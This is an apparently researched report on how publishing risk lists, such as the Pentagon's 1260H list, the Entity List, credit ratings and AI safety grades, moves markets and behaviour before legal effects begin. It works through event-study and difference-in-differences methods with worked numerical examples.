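# Announcement effects of publicly ranking countries, firms or models by AI risk

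## What announcement effects are and how they are measured

A *risk list* is a document that names, grades or sorts countries, firms or AI models by risk. Governments, international bodies, rating agencies and AI companies publish them. People often change their behaviour when a list comes out, even if the law doesn't require it. An *announcement effect* is a change in behaviour that publishing a listing causes, apart from any legal duty the listing creates. On February 13, 2026, the Pentagon posted a list of companies that it accuses of aiding the Chinese military, with Alibaba, Baidu and BYD among the new names, and withdrew it minutes later. Alibaba's and Baidu's New York-traded shares still fell before recovering part of the loss, Hawkins and O'Keeffe reported in *US briefly names Alibaba, Baidu as firms aiding Chinese military*.

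An exporter that stops shipping chips to a foreign firm because a listing has made unlicensed shipments illegal is complying with the law, which does not count as an announcement effect. If the exporter stops a month before the rule takes effect, or also stops shipping office furniture that the rule does not cover, the law does not fully explain its behavior, and the extra caution is an announcement effect.

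### The timeline of a listing

A listing can have five dates: assessment, leak, publication, the start of legal consequences, and sometimes removal. The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", called the *1260H list* after a section of a 2021 defence act, has had all five. On October 7, 2025, Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg wrote to congressional leaders that the department had concluded that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD belonged on the list. Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025) made this public in late November. After a false start in February, the Pentagon formally published the updated list on June 8, 2026. Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) gives June 30 as the start of the ban on direct defence contracts. The June update added 65 names and removed 10 older ones because the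 Pentagon had determined that those 10 do not operate in the United States, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

June 30 is the *effective date*, the day a listing's legal consequences begin. *Anticipation* is whatever investors did before publication because they expected the listing. The weeks between publication and the effective date are the most useful for research because the law does not bind yet, so any change must have another cause. For lists that never acquire legal force, this period has no end. One example is the public *grey list* of countries under increased monitoring, which carries no formal sanctions. It is kept by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing.

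| Kind of list | Publisher | What it names or ranks | Formal consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit ratings | Private rating agencies | Borrowers, both firms and governments | None directly, though some regulations and fund rules refer to the grades |
| Entity List | US Commerce Department | Foreign parties | Exports to them need a licence |
| 1260H list | Pentagon | "Chinese military companies" | No direct defence contracts from June 30, 2026 |
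| FATF grey list | FATF | Countries with weak controls on illicit money | None |
| Supply-chain-risk label | Pentagon | A single supplier | Possible exclusion from defence work |
| Safety grades | Non-profit groups | AI companies | None |
| *Risk tiers* | AI developers or regulators | AI models, by level of dangerous capability | Usually safeguards, binding in law only if a regulator sets them |
| Country rankings | International organisations, research groups | Countries, by the quality of their rules and institutions | None, as a rule |

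### Four channels

The simplest explanation for why people react to a ranking before the law requires them to is that they learn something from it. If this *information channel* is at work, bigger surprises should produce bigger reactions. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, found this pattern in 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. After adjusting for the market's own movement, shares rose 0.97% on the day when earnings beat analysts' forecasts, fell 0.68% when earnings disappointed, and barely moved when earnings were close to forecast. A risk list that works through information should likewise cause a large reaction for an obscure firm that nobody had examined, and almost none where newspapers had long since reported the grounds for the listing.

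A published list can also affect people who learn nothing new from it, because they expect others to react to the same public signal. This is the *coordination channel*. For example, every lender to a firm may already know that it is shaky but be content to keep lending as long as the others do. Publication can then start a run by making each lender worry that the others will leave. A reaction to facts that were already known suggests that this channel is at work. A stronger test would compare a published assessment with an identical one sent privately to each lender. If lenders react only to the information, they should respond the same way to both, but if they react to one another, they should run only after publication. The effect should also be strongest where each party's loss depends on who else leaves, as with bank deposits and short-term debt.

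Hawkins and O'Keeffe wrote that the 1260H list carries few immediate legal repercussions but that observers treat it as "a red flag that can precede more punitive trade restrictions". Investors who sell for that reason are responding through the *expected-law channel*, in which people react because they expect legal restrictions, or closer attention from their supervisors, to follow. This channel should mainly hurt firms that the expected law could affect. Shares in a listed company with American customers and shareholders should fall, while shares in a purely domestic company on the same list should not. Prices should also move when restrictions become more or less likely without any change to the list, for example after a court ruling or a summit.

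*Stigma* is the part of the penalty that exceeds what the listing's information justifies, or that outlasts the listing. It is the hardest of the four channels to measure because it is what remains after the other three have been estimated. Removal from a list offers a good test. If a lender still charges the firm extra a year after the publisher has withdrawn both the accusation and the legal threat, there must be some other reason. Mistaken listings offer a better test because they never contained any information. *De-risking*, where banks or suppliers drop a whole class of customers instead of assessing each one, looks like stigma to a harmless customer, but the bank may be acting out of fear of its supervisor, which belongs to the expected-law channel.

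In practice the channels operate together. *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reported that Chinese companies feared both harm to their reputations and tougher sanctions. All four channels would lower a firm's share price on the day of publication, so measuring the fall more precisely will not separate them, but comparing firms might. The standard approach is to regress each firm's reaction on its characteristics, such as its American revenue, short-term debt or earlier press coverage. MacKinlay points out that investors may use the same characteristics to guess which firms will be listed. Shares in the firms with the most to lose would then have fallen earliest, and the relation between characteristics and reactions could disappear on the day itself.

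Ranked parties also change their conduct in response to being ranked. This is called *reactivity*, and it can mean real improvement or only better paperwork.

### The event study

For share prices the usual tool is the *event study*, which measures *abnormal returns* in a short window around a dated announcement. An abnormal return is a share's return minus the return predicted from the market's movement that day:

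abnormal return = R − (a + b × M)

R is the share's return and M is the market's. The coefficient b is the percentage by which the share usually moves when the market moves 1%, and a is the share's average daily return when the market's return is zero. The researcher estimates both by fitting a straight line to returns from before the event, leaving out the event window so that the event doesn't affect the prediction. MacKinlay's example uses 250 trading days. EventStudyTools, a site for practitioners, cites research in which the length of this period made little difference beyond about 100 days. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over the event window.

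Choosing the event date takes more care than the arithmetic. *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya et al., 2023) defines the event date as the day the market first learns of the event, so for a leaked list it is the day of the leak. When news arrives in stages, each stage can have its own event date. *The Price of Permission* (2026), which studies a change in which firms were eligible for two families of share indexes, uses August 4, 2023, when the change was announced, and September 1, when the provisional result became visible.

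Suppose a company joins a risk list on a day when the market falls 1%, and its share price falls 7%. Its b is 1.2 and its a is close enough to zero to ignore, so the model predicts a return of 1.2 × −1% = −1.2%. The abnormal return is therefore −7% − (−1.2%) = −5.8%. If the model's errors on ordinary days have a standard deviation of 2%, this error is 2.9 standard deviations. If the errors are also normally distributed, one at least this large in either direction occurs on about one trading day in 270, or roughly once a year. So something probably happened to this company that day, though the calculation cannot identify the list as the cause.

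Widening the window to two days weakens the result. If the share recovers 0.8% against the market on the following day, the two-day sum is −5.0%. The standard deviation of a two-day sum is 2% × √2, or about 2.8%, so the fall is about 1.8 standard deviations and would no longer be significant in a conventional test. However, a one-day window misses the reaction to a list published after the market closed, so researchers commonly include the next day.

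A smaller effect on a single firm is very hard to detect. MacKinlay calculates that with the same 2% spread, a standard test would detect a true effect of 2% only 17% of the time for one firm, against 99% for 20 firms. For a true effect of 0.5%, even 20 firms give only a 20% chance of detection. These figures assume that the firms' abnormal returns are independent. This is rarely true of government lists, because companies from one country that are added on the same afternoon are all affected by anything else that moves that country's shares. Researchers can allow for this overlap by treating the group as one portfolio, but the estimate is then less precise than the number of firms suggests.

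### Where the measurements go wrong

Publishers' reasons for listing a company or country may have been affecting it long before the listing. A rating agency may downgrade a company after its sales have collapsed, and a country with weak banking supervision may have been losing foreign investors for years. If a share halved during the year used to estimate the model, its intercept, a, will be around minus a quarter of a percent a day. This lowers the predicted return by half a percentage point over two days and by 25 points over 100 days. If the company's troubles stop getting worse, the listing will seem to have helped it.

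The same problem can be mistaken for a leak. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, distinguish selection, where some kinds of firm are more likely to be chosen, from anticipation, where people see the choice coming. They re-examined companies joining the S&P 500, whose shares tend to climb before the announcement. This climb, which many had attributed to investors buying early, disappeared once the comparison properly accounted for what kind of firms these were.

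Genuine anticipation works in the opposite direction and hides part of the effect. Suppose a share is worth 100 if its company stays off a list and 90 if it is listed. If investors put the chance of listing at 70%, the share will trade at 93. If the company is listed, the share drops to 90 on publication day, a fall of only 3.2%, although listing reduces its value by 10%. If the company unexpectedly stays off the list, the share rises 7.5%. When the Pentagon formally published its list in June 2026, eight months after the letter to Congress, Alibaba's American shares were down 1% that afternoon, Baidu's 2.1% and BYD's 0.7%, according to Fortune (2026). These figures are not adjusted for market movements. Investors may not have cared much, or they may have already sold, and the day's prices alone are not enough to tell which. MacKinlay counts anticipation among the method's known failures.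 Legislators debate new regulation in public for months, and prices gradually reflect its cost as passage becomes more likely.

Other news in the window is the most obvious source of error, and the market adjustment removes it only if b is right. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu reworked a study of November 21, 2008, when word leaked that Timothy Geithner would become US Treasury Secretary. Over 11 trading days, financial firms connected to Geithner earned about 2 to 3% more than those without connections. But the market rose more than 6% on each of the first two days and later fell 8.4% in one day. The connected firms had an average b of 1.43, against 0.83 for the others, so their prices would have moved more whoever got the job. The researchers then built a comparison portfolio from all traded companies, weighted to track the connected firms before the leak. The estimated effects shrank to between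 −0.3% and 0.4%, not statistically different from zero.

Even so, they judge the ordinary method reliable for short windows when the timing of events is as good as random. The timing of risk lists often is not, since governments tend to publish them during trade disputes that are moving the same shares. In a simulation with a true effect of 3%, the standard model overstated the effect by 2.7 percentage points when events tended to fall on days when a market factor it left out was high.

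Many of the parties on these lists have no share price. The router maker TP-Link, which was on the withdrawn February list alongside Alibaba, is privately held. For such companies, and for countries and individual AI models, researchers need other records, such as loans, trade, contracts or downloads. These records are often monthly or quarterly, which makes estimates much less precise. MacKinlay shows that for a 1% effect across 50 securities, the chance of detection falls from 94% with daily data to 12% with monthly data.

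### Two methods that need no share price

*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in a listed group with the change in a similar unlisted group. If foreign lending to newly listed countries falls 10% in a year while lending to comparable countries falls 4%, the estimated effect of the listing is a fall of 6 percentage points. This removes the influence of anything that affected both groups, such as a global rise in interest rates. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which researchers can partly check by looking at earlier years. If lenders shift money from listed countries to unlisted ones, the comparison group gains from the listing and the estimate comes out too large. Economists also use the term "event study" for a month-by-month version of this method.

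*Regression discontinuity in time* does not use a comparison group. The researcher takes a frequent series, such as an AI model's daily downloads, fits one trend to the days before publication and another to the days after, and measures the gap between them on publication day. In an invented example, if the earlier trend reaches 42,000 downloads that day and the later one starts at 37,000, the estimated effect is a loss of 5,000 a day. A blog post, *Regression Discontinuity and Event Studies in Time Series* (2017), notes that this closely resembles the older financial method, which also models the period before an event and attributes any systematic forecast error afterwards to the event. The two methods have similar weaknesses. A rival's product launch on the same day would produce the same gap, and the method will miss customers who leave slowly, as their contracts come up for renewal.

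## Credit ratings: does a published grade tell markets anything new?

A credit rating is an agency's opinion, expressed as a letter grade, of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's scale runs from Aaa, the safest, down to C, and its main rivals, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, use similar ones. Each step is called a notch. John Moody sold the first ratings in 1909, so economists have had longer to study them than any other kind of risk list. They can also usually observe the price of the rated debt. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the current price. When investors come to think a borrower is riskier, the bond's price falls and its yield rises.

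Ratings also have legal weight. US regulations have barred various financial institutions from holding "speculative-grade" (low-rated) bonds since as early as 1936, and pension funds often have similar guidelines (Boot and Milbourn, 2002, *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms*). When a bond's price falls after a downgrade, some investors may have learned something, while others may have had to sell regardless of what they thought. To separate these explanations, researchers have looked for cases in which one of them couldn't apply.

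### Prices around a downgrade

Shares tend to fall when an agency downgrades a company and move very little when it upgrades one. *Bankruptcy Probability Changes and the Differential Informativeness of Bond Upgrades and Downgrades* reports that Holthausen and Leftwich (1986) and Hand, Holthausen and Leftwich (1992) both found this pattern. Estimates of the size of the fall vary widely. Wansley and Clauretie (1985) found an average abnormal return of −0.12% around downgrades, while Jorion and Zhang (2007) found −4.43%. Most of the price adjustment happens in the weeks or months before the announcement, partly because agencies and investors read the same accounts.

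Upgrades matter less to shareholders than downgrades, plausibly for several reasons. Managers publicise good news faster than bad news, so an upgrade often confirms what the company has already announced. Shares in upgraded companies tend to outperform in the eleven months before the upgrade, which fits this explanation. Default risk also rises faster towards the bottom of the scale, so a notch down can change the odds of default by more than a notch up. Finally, some holders have to sell a bond when it falls to speculative grade, but nobody has to buy one when it returns to investment grade.

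Bond prices respond more evenly to upgrades and downgrades. Hand and colleagues found reactions to both, although the results weakened when they excluded announcements that coincided with other disclosures.

Agencies often put a borrower on a watch list, or "under review", before they downgrade it. If investors react to new information, the warning should move prices more than the downgrade that follows. Followill and Martell, in *Bond Review and Rating Change Announcements*, found that shares fell significantly when an agency announced a review, and that the later downgrade had a negligible effect. Agencies' press releases also moved prices, while later newspaper reports of the same facts barely moved them.

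In *The price impact of rating announcements*, Micu, Remolona and Wooldridge studied share prices and credit default swaps, which are contracts that insure a lender against default. They too found the largest effect when an agency put a borrower on review for a downgrade, but actual rating changes also moved prices, as did a second agency's announcement after a first agency had made a similar one. Investors may treat the two agencies as partly independent judges, or they may care how many official labels have changed.

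### New labels, same borrowers

In April 1982 Moody's split its grades more finely, so that an A-rated company became A1, A2 or A3. It regraded all bonds at once without notice, and the companies themselves had not changed. Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, found that when a new grade was better than expected, the company's debt rose in value and its shares fell. When the grade was worse than expected, the reverse happened. The company's total value did not change in either case.

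A good grade should lower a company's share price if it tells investors only that the company is less risky than they thought. Suppose a company owes 80 and will certainly be worth 100. The lenders' claim is worth 80 and the shareholders' is worth 20. If the company will instead be worth either 60 or 140, with equal chances, its average value is still 100. But the lenders now get 60 or 80, an average of 70, and the shareholders get 0 or 60, an average of 30. If investors thought the company was the risky kind and learn that it is the safe kind, 10 therefore moves from shareholders to lenders. By the same logic, when shares fall after an ordinary downgrade, investors must be reacting to something besides risk, such as lower profits or more expensive borrowing.

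Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) object in *The Value of Ratings* that no modern experiment of this kind can isolate the effect of the information in ratings. By 1982 many regulations and investment mandates referred to ratings. Investors could see that a company moved from A to A3 was closer to speculative grade, and they might have marked down its bonds because they expected fewer institutions to be able to hold them later.

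A 2010 change to the ratings of American local governments avoids some of this problem. Moody's had long rated borrowers such as cities and school districts on a separate scale, which measured how likely each was to need extraordinary help from a higher level of government. In April and May 2010 it moved them to the scale it used for companies and countries, which measures expected losses. Ratings on more than $2.2 trillion of bonds rose by up to three notches, though Moody's said it had not changed its view of anyone's credit. Most investors in this market are private individuals, who are much less affected by rules that refer to ratings.

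In *Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2018) compared upgraded bonds with bonds that were not upgraded, filtering trades by size to focus on small investors. They concluded that ratings matter to investors independently of regulation. According to Houben's (2019) digest of the paper, yields responded most for the bonds with the largest upgrades, and ratings mattered most where investors had little other information.

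Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2015), in *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, checked that the upgraded municipalities had not become safer. S&P had only one scale, and its grades for the upgraded municipalities and the others did not diverge. Yet the upgraded municipalities paid about 0.4 percentage points less than the others on new bonds over the next three years, in a sample where the average yield was 2.8%. They also increased their borrowing by about 22% more.

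The new labels had effects outside the bond market. More than 18,000 municipal entities got higher grades and responded by disclosing less to investors, according to *The Effect of Credit Ratings on Disclosure*. Cunha, Ferreira and Silva, in *Can Credit Rating Agencies Affect Election Outcomes?*, found that sitting politicians in upgraded municipalities won more votes and were more likely to keep their jobs, although the upgrades came from a change in Moody's notation.

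*Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* (2021) disputes that investors learned anything. Moody's had officially discussed the purpose of the change as early as 2002, and for most bonds it followed an algorithm it had already published. Anyone could have worked out most of the new grades in advance, so a well-informed market should have adjusted before they appeared. On this view, investors were fixated on the label. The objection seems right about the market as a whole, but individuals could still have learned something. A small investor who looks up only a bond's letter grade would react on the day it changed, believing it was news.

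The 1909 ratings allow a cleaner test, since no regulation or mandate referred to them. Moody published letter grades for most listed railroad bonds in a book that investors had not anticipated. Bernstein and colleagues compared bonds whose grades were worse than their yields had implied with bonds that got the same grade without a negative surprise. Yields on the bonds with the negative surprise rose by 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points, or $1.40 to $2.60 a year on a typical $1,000 bond. Yields in the two groups had not been diverging beforehand. Yields rose little for companies with elite bankers on their boards, which suggests that a good reputation could substitute for a good grade.

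Moody relied mostly on information that investors could have found themselves. Several manuals, including his own, published the accounts, and the researchers could largely reproduce the grades from those accounts. They argue that a simple letter helped less expert investors understand complicated data. As further evidence, they found that the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed for rated bonds, as expected if expert traders had lost some of their advantage.

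Coordination could also explain part of this. Within months, newspapers were printing tables that compared the yields of bonds with the same grade and recommending trades based on the differences. Once traders expect others to price bonds by grade, they can profit by doing the same, whether or not the grade is right.

### When rules refer to the grade

A change in the legal status of grades can move prices even when the grades stay the same. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) describes a study by Kisgen and Strahan (2010) of Dominion Bond Rating Service, an agency whose grades became valid for regulatory purposes. Yields then fell for companies that Dominion rated higher than the already certified agencies did. Investors could already see Dominion's grades, so the fall came from the rules. Private rules can have the same effect. When Lehman Brothers changed the criteria for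 its bond indexes in 2005, some bonds moved automatically from high yield to investment grade and earned positive abnormal returns.

Most agencies are also reluctant to rate a company above its home government, a policy called the sovereign ceiling. When they downgrade a government, they usually downgrade companies at the ceiling too, but often not the slightly weaker companies below it. *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha and colleagues, 2017) compares 73 companies at or above the ceiling with similar companies below it. In the year of a government downgrade, the first group's investment fell 8.9 percentage points, from 26.6% of capital to 17.7%, while the comparison group's fell 2.6 points. Yields on the first group's bonds also rose more.

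The companies with better credit suffered more, which is hard to explain by anything investors learned about them. The more the downgrade raised the capital that banks had to hold against their loans, the larger the effects were. This suggests that regulation was the cause, although the researchers warn that their sample is too small to be sure.

Gande and Parsley (2005), whom Almeida and colleagues cite, found that a government's downgrade spills over into other countries' credit spreads, the extra yield that investors demand for lending to a risky borrower. Many downgrades happen during international crises, such as those in Asia and Russia in the late 1990s, so it is hard to tell a spillover from a shock that hit several countries at once.

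Under rules the European Union adopted in 2013, rating agencies publish a calendar each December with the dates of the next year's sovereign ratings. An agency can depart from the calendar if it explains why. Announcements must come on a Friday, after EU markets close and at least an hour before they reopen, so investors have a weekend to read the agency's reasons before they can trade. But everybody knows when a downgrade might come, so some will sell beforehand. The weekend timing also makes the effect of a rating harder to measure, because Monday's prices reflect the whole weekend's news.

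Moody's downgraded the United States from Aaa to Aa1 after markets closed on Friday, May 16, 2025. The downgrade told investors little new, since S&P had removed the country's top grade in 2011, Fitch had done so in 2023, and Moody's had given the country a negative outlook in November 2023. On Monday the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds rose above 5% before falling back, and the S&P 500 share index ended the day almost unchanged. The downgrade may not have caused even the brief rise in yields, because over the same weekend a congressional committee had advanced a tax bill that investors expected to add to the debt.

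### How a downgrade can make itself accurate

The arguments so far treat the borrower's risk as something that exists before the agency grades it. But a downgrade can also raise that risk:

1. An agency lowers a company's grade.
2. Lenders charge the company more. They may trust the agency, rules may limit who can hold the debt, or the loan contract may raise the interest rate automatically after a downgrade.
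3. The company pays more interest out of the same earnings, which brings it closer to default.
4. The lower grade is now accurate, even if it was too harsh at first.

Rating triggers, clauses that penalise a borrower after a downgrade, are common. In a 2002 Moody's survey cited by Manso, 87.5% of companies reported having them.

Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits (2006), in the published version of Boot and Milbourn's paper, argue that a company can sometimes deserve either of two grades, depending on which one lenders believe. In a simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, a company borrows 100 and chooses between two projects. The safe project always pays 150. The risky project has an 80% chance of paying 160 and otherwise pays nothing, for an average of 128. Lenders can't see which project the company picks, and competition forces them to charge only enough to break even. If they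 expect the safe project, they ask for 100 back. If they expect the risky one, they ask for 125, because they will be repaid only 80% of the time.

| Lenders expect | Repayment | Company's expected profit from the safe project | Company's expected profit from the risky project | Company chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe project | 100 | 150 − 100 = 50 | 80% × (160 − 100) = 48 | Safe |
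| Risky project | 125 | 150 − 125 = 25 | 80% × (160 − 125) = 28 | Risky |

In both rows, the agency's forecast and the lenders' beliefs turn out to be right. If the agency gives the company a top grade and lenders believe it, the company never defaults. If the agency gives it a poor grade, the company gambles and defaults 20% of the time. But the poor grade wastes 22, the difference between 150 and 128.

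The company chooses the safe project whenever its average repayment is below 110. If some lenders charge 100 and the rest charge 125, the average is below 110 when the first group supplies more than 60% of the loan. So if pension funds and other institutions that follow ratings supply more than 60%, a top grade is enough to make the company choose the safe project. The remaining lenders can work this out and will charge 100 too. In this model the agency is useful even if it knows nothing that lenders don't, partly because rules tie institutions to ratings.

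Both outcomes are possible only for companies in the middle. If the safe project paid 155, the company would choose it even at the higher repayment, and if it paid 145, the company would gamble even at the lower one. The grade would not change the company's choice in either case.

Manso finds a similar split in a model of a company whose interest rate depends on its rating and whose owners can default when the debt becomes too expensive. Even though the rating agency cares only about accuracy, the model can have a "soft" outcome with high grades and few defaults and a "tough" one with low grades and many defaults. In Manso's main numerical example, expected losses from bankruptcy are about 10% of the company's assets in the tough outcome and close to zero in the soft one. When both outcomes are possible, a small shock can push a highly rated company down several notches or straight into default.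 The two outcomes arise when the company's earnings tend to return to a long-run average, but there is only one outcome under another standard assumption, that earnings grow by random percentages.

Rating agencies have struggled with this circularity. In December 2001, shortly after the collapse of Enron, an energy company with several rating triggers, S&P explained why it usually left triggers out of its grades: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". By 2004 it had accepted that triggers could affect a grade. In 2002 Moody's began to test whether companies could survive their triggers taking effect. Manso argues that failing such a test does not justify a downgrade, because the same company might be sound under more lenient grades that would be equally accurate.

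Manso also suggests that a small fee from borrowers would give agencies a reason to prefer the lenient outcome, and agencies do seem to be lenient. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade a company if doing so would raise its borrowing costs. Some of this could be a sensible effort to avoid needless defaults, but the effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients, which looks more like a conflict of interest. The banks that made the loans priced this in and more often sold the loans where the conflict was greatest. The investors who bought them did not price it in to the same extent.

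### What carries over to AI grades

Given the 1909 evidence, it would be unsurprising if a simple grade for an AI company influenced investors or customers, even when the assessor used only public documents. Few customers will read a long safety policy, just as few small investors worked through railroad accounts. The effect should grow if contracts or regulations start to refer to the grade. A bad grade could also lead to worse ones if it costs the company money that it would have spent on safety, but nothing in the credit literature indicates how likely that is.

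The main difference is that borrowers default often enough for people to check the grades. Suppose an agency says that each of 1,000 companies has a 1% chance of defaulting this year. About 10 will default if the agency is right, but about 30 will if the true risk is 3%, which would make the mistake fairly obvious. Defaults cluster in recessions, so a proper check takes several years of data. Bonds with higher grades have defaulted less often.

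An assessor might give each of six AI companies a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If that estimate is right, and the risks are independent, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 94%. If the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is still 55%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence about whether the assessor had been wrong by a factor of ten, and a catastrophe would come too late to be a useful correction.

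Assessors can check narrower claims, such as whether a company published the tests it promised or how often outsiders get past a model's safeguards. Those facts don't settle the probability of a catastrophe, and two competent assessors may disagree about it indefinitely, so leniency is hard to detect. Herpfer and Maturana could show that rating agencies were lenient with some clients partly because there were many comparable borrowers whose debts did not create the same conflict. But there are only a few leading AI developers, and they often assign risk tiers to their own models.

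## Entity lists: share prices before the restrictions bind

A bad credit rating leaves a company free to borrow from any willing lender, but some government lists impose legal restrictions. A company's share price can fall after such a listing simply because investors expect a restriction and estimate its cost. Among US lists, the *Entity List* restricts exports within days of publication, whereas the *1260H list* of "Chinese military companies" restricted very little for its first five years. The 1260H list's early effects on share prices must therefore have come from something other than the law then in force.

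### What each list does

The Commerce Department puts foreign parties on the Entity List if it considers them a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters then need a licence to supply them, which the department refuses by default for most Chinese companies. The requirement usually covers everything subject to US export rules, including low-tech goods that most other foreign customers can buy without a licence. It also applies to some foreign exporters whose products depend on American components or technology. A committee of government departments can add a name by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*). The restrictions usually begin five calendar days after the announcement.

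The U.S. Entity List began in 1997 to keep exports from reaching makers of weapons of mass destruction. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa count 3,313 names from 88 countries, 1,097 of them Chinese, in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (2026). Before 2018 the Commerce Department never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year. Since then it has added an average of 140 a year, including 308 in 2024.

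The Pentagon's 1260H list covers Chinese companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. For years a listing mainly served as a warning. A later defence act barred the Pentagon from contracting directly with listed companies from June 30, 2026, and from buying their goods and services through other suppliers from June 30, 2027, with an exception for components. Other laws have started to use the list. WilmerHale notes that the "Biosecure" provisions, which will stop recipients of federal money from spending it on certain biotechnology companies, rely partly on the list to define those companies.

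The Treasury keeps a third list, of Chinese companies whose shares Americans may not trade. Investors in a company on the 1260H list have reason to fear this trading ban more than the procurement ban, since few of the big Chinese technology companies sell much to the Pentagon.

### From Tencent to Alibaba

On January 6, 2025, the Pentagon added Tencent, the owner of WeChat, and CATL, the world's largest maker of electric-car batteries, to its list of Chinese military companies. The ban on Pentagon contracts with listed companies would not take effect for almost 18 months. On January 7, Tencent's shares fell about 7% in Hong Kong, where the Hang Seng index fell about 1%, and CATL's fell about 3% in Shenzhen. Both companies called their listing a mistake, and Tencent spent HK$1.5 billion that day buying back its own shares.

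Investors had a precedent in the phone maker Xiaomi. In January 2021 the Pentagon put Xiaomi on a predecessor of the list, when an executive order barred Americans from investing in the companies on it. Xiaomi's shares fell about 10% in a day. They rose in March, when a federal judge blocked the ban, and in May the Pentagon agreed to drop the designation. The rise in March fits the expected-law channel, because the ruling blocked the ban without changing the list. But the judge also found the Pentagon's evidence badly flawed, so some investors may have been reassured about Xiaomi itself.

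By the end of February 2025 Tencent's shares were well above their price before the company was put on the list, helped by a rally in Chinese technology shares that followed the success of the AI company DeepSeek. In May CATL raised about $4.6 billion by selling shares in Hong Kong, and the shares rose 16% on their first day, although a congressional committee had urged two American banks to leave the deal. CATL did not offer the shares to investors inside the United States, so the people most exposed to a future investment ban were not among the buyers.

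In February 2026 the Pentagon published and then withdrew a list of Chinese military companies, which comes fairly close to an experiment. Charter 97 (2026) reported that Alibaba initially fell 5% and Baidu 4.5% in trading outside regular hours on February 13. The shares recovered part of the loss as the withdrawal became known. Caixin Global's *Pentagon Retracts Chinese Military Companies List Twice in Two Days* (2026) describes how the notice then disappeared from the Federal Register a second time on the evening of February 14. Chan's *Alibaba leads tech slide after Pentagon briefly shows blacklist* reported that when Hong Kong opened on Monday, Alibaba fell more than 3% and BYD and Baidu about 1%.

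| 2026 | What had happened | Alibaba | Baidu | BYD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 13, New York, outside regular hours | Pentagon posts the list | −5% | −4.5% | – |
| February 16, Hong Kong | Pentagon has withdrawn the list | more than −3% | about −1% | about −1% |
| June 8, New York, afternoon | Pentagon formally publishes the list | −1% | −2.1% | −0.7% |
| June 9, Hong Kong | First trading since publication | −1.4% | rose in early trading | rose in early trading |

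After the document's withdrawal on February 13, investors still knew that the Pentagon believed these companies were helping the Chinese army, and they had known about the letter to Congress since November. The withdrawal changed only the chance of legal consequences, and some analysts took it as a sign that Washington did not want to upset Beijing before a summit. If investors cared only about the accusation, the shares should not have recovered, so the partial recovery favours the expected-law channel.

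Monday's fall in Hong Kong complicates this a little, because that market was closed when the list appeared and could first react only after the Pentagon had withdrawn it. Perhaps investors expected the Pentagon to publish the list again. They may also have been selling Chinese technology shares in general, which these figures can't rule out because they aren't adjusted for the market's movement.

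*Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China's biggest companies* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reported that White House officials had objected to the removal of two Chinese memory-chip makers from the list, not to the inclusion of Alibaba. They feared that the removal would suggest the two companies were no longer a threat and help them compete with Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix. The June version restored both chip makers and otherwise changed little, so those who took the withdrawal as a reprieve for Alibaba had misread it.

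### Why June was so quiet

The obvious explanation for the small falls in June is anticipation, since investors had already seen both the letter and the withdrawn list. A letter from Senator Rick Scott's office had also argued for listing Alibaba, citing a *Financial Times* report on a White House memo that accused the company of giving customer data to the Chinese military.

Tencent lost about 6% relative to the market in January 2025. If a listing would lower Alibaba's shares by the same amount, its 1% fall on the day implies that investors had already put the chance of a listing at five in six, because the remaining one-sixth of 6% is 1%. If a listing would lower them by only 2%, the same fall implies a chance of one in two. Five in six seems high for a listing that the government had withdrawn twice, and Zhang and Qi called the designation a surprise in *Alibaba and WuXi AppTec decline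 in Hong Kong*. So investors probably also thought that a listing mattered less than it had seemed to in January 2025.

Tang (2026) points out in *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD as aiding* that a company on the Pentagon's list can still do business in the United States. Tencent had been on the list for 17 months without an investment ban. The stated grounds for listing were also thin. The Pentagon named Alibaba, Baidu and BYD because of their affiliation with the Chinese ministry that oversees industry and technology. O'Keeffe notes that China requires private companies to work with its armed forces, so the Pentagon could in theory justify listing almost any Chinese company with a presence in the United States. A label that could apply to so many companies gives investors little information about any one of them.

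Some investors may have doubted that Washington would go further. The two countries had a trade truce, and President Trump had said in January that he would welcome Chinese carmakers that built plants in the United States. But WNYC's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese* reported that some American lawmakers intended to seek a ban on Chinese electric vehicles, which would deny BYD that opportunity.

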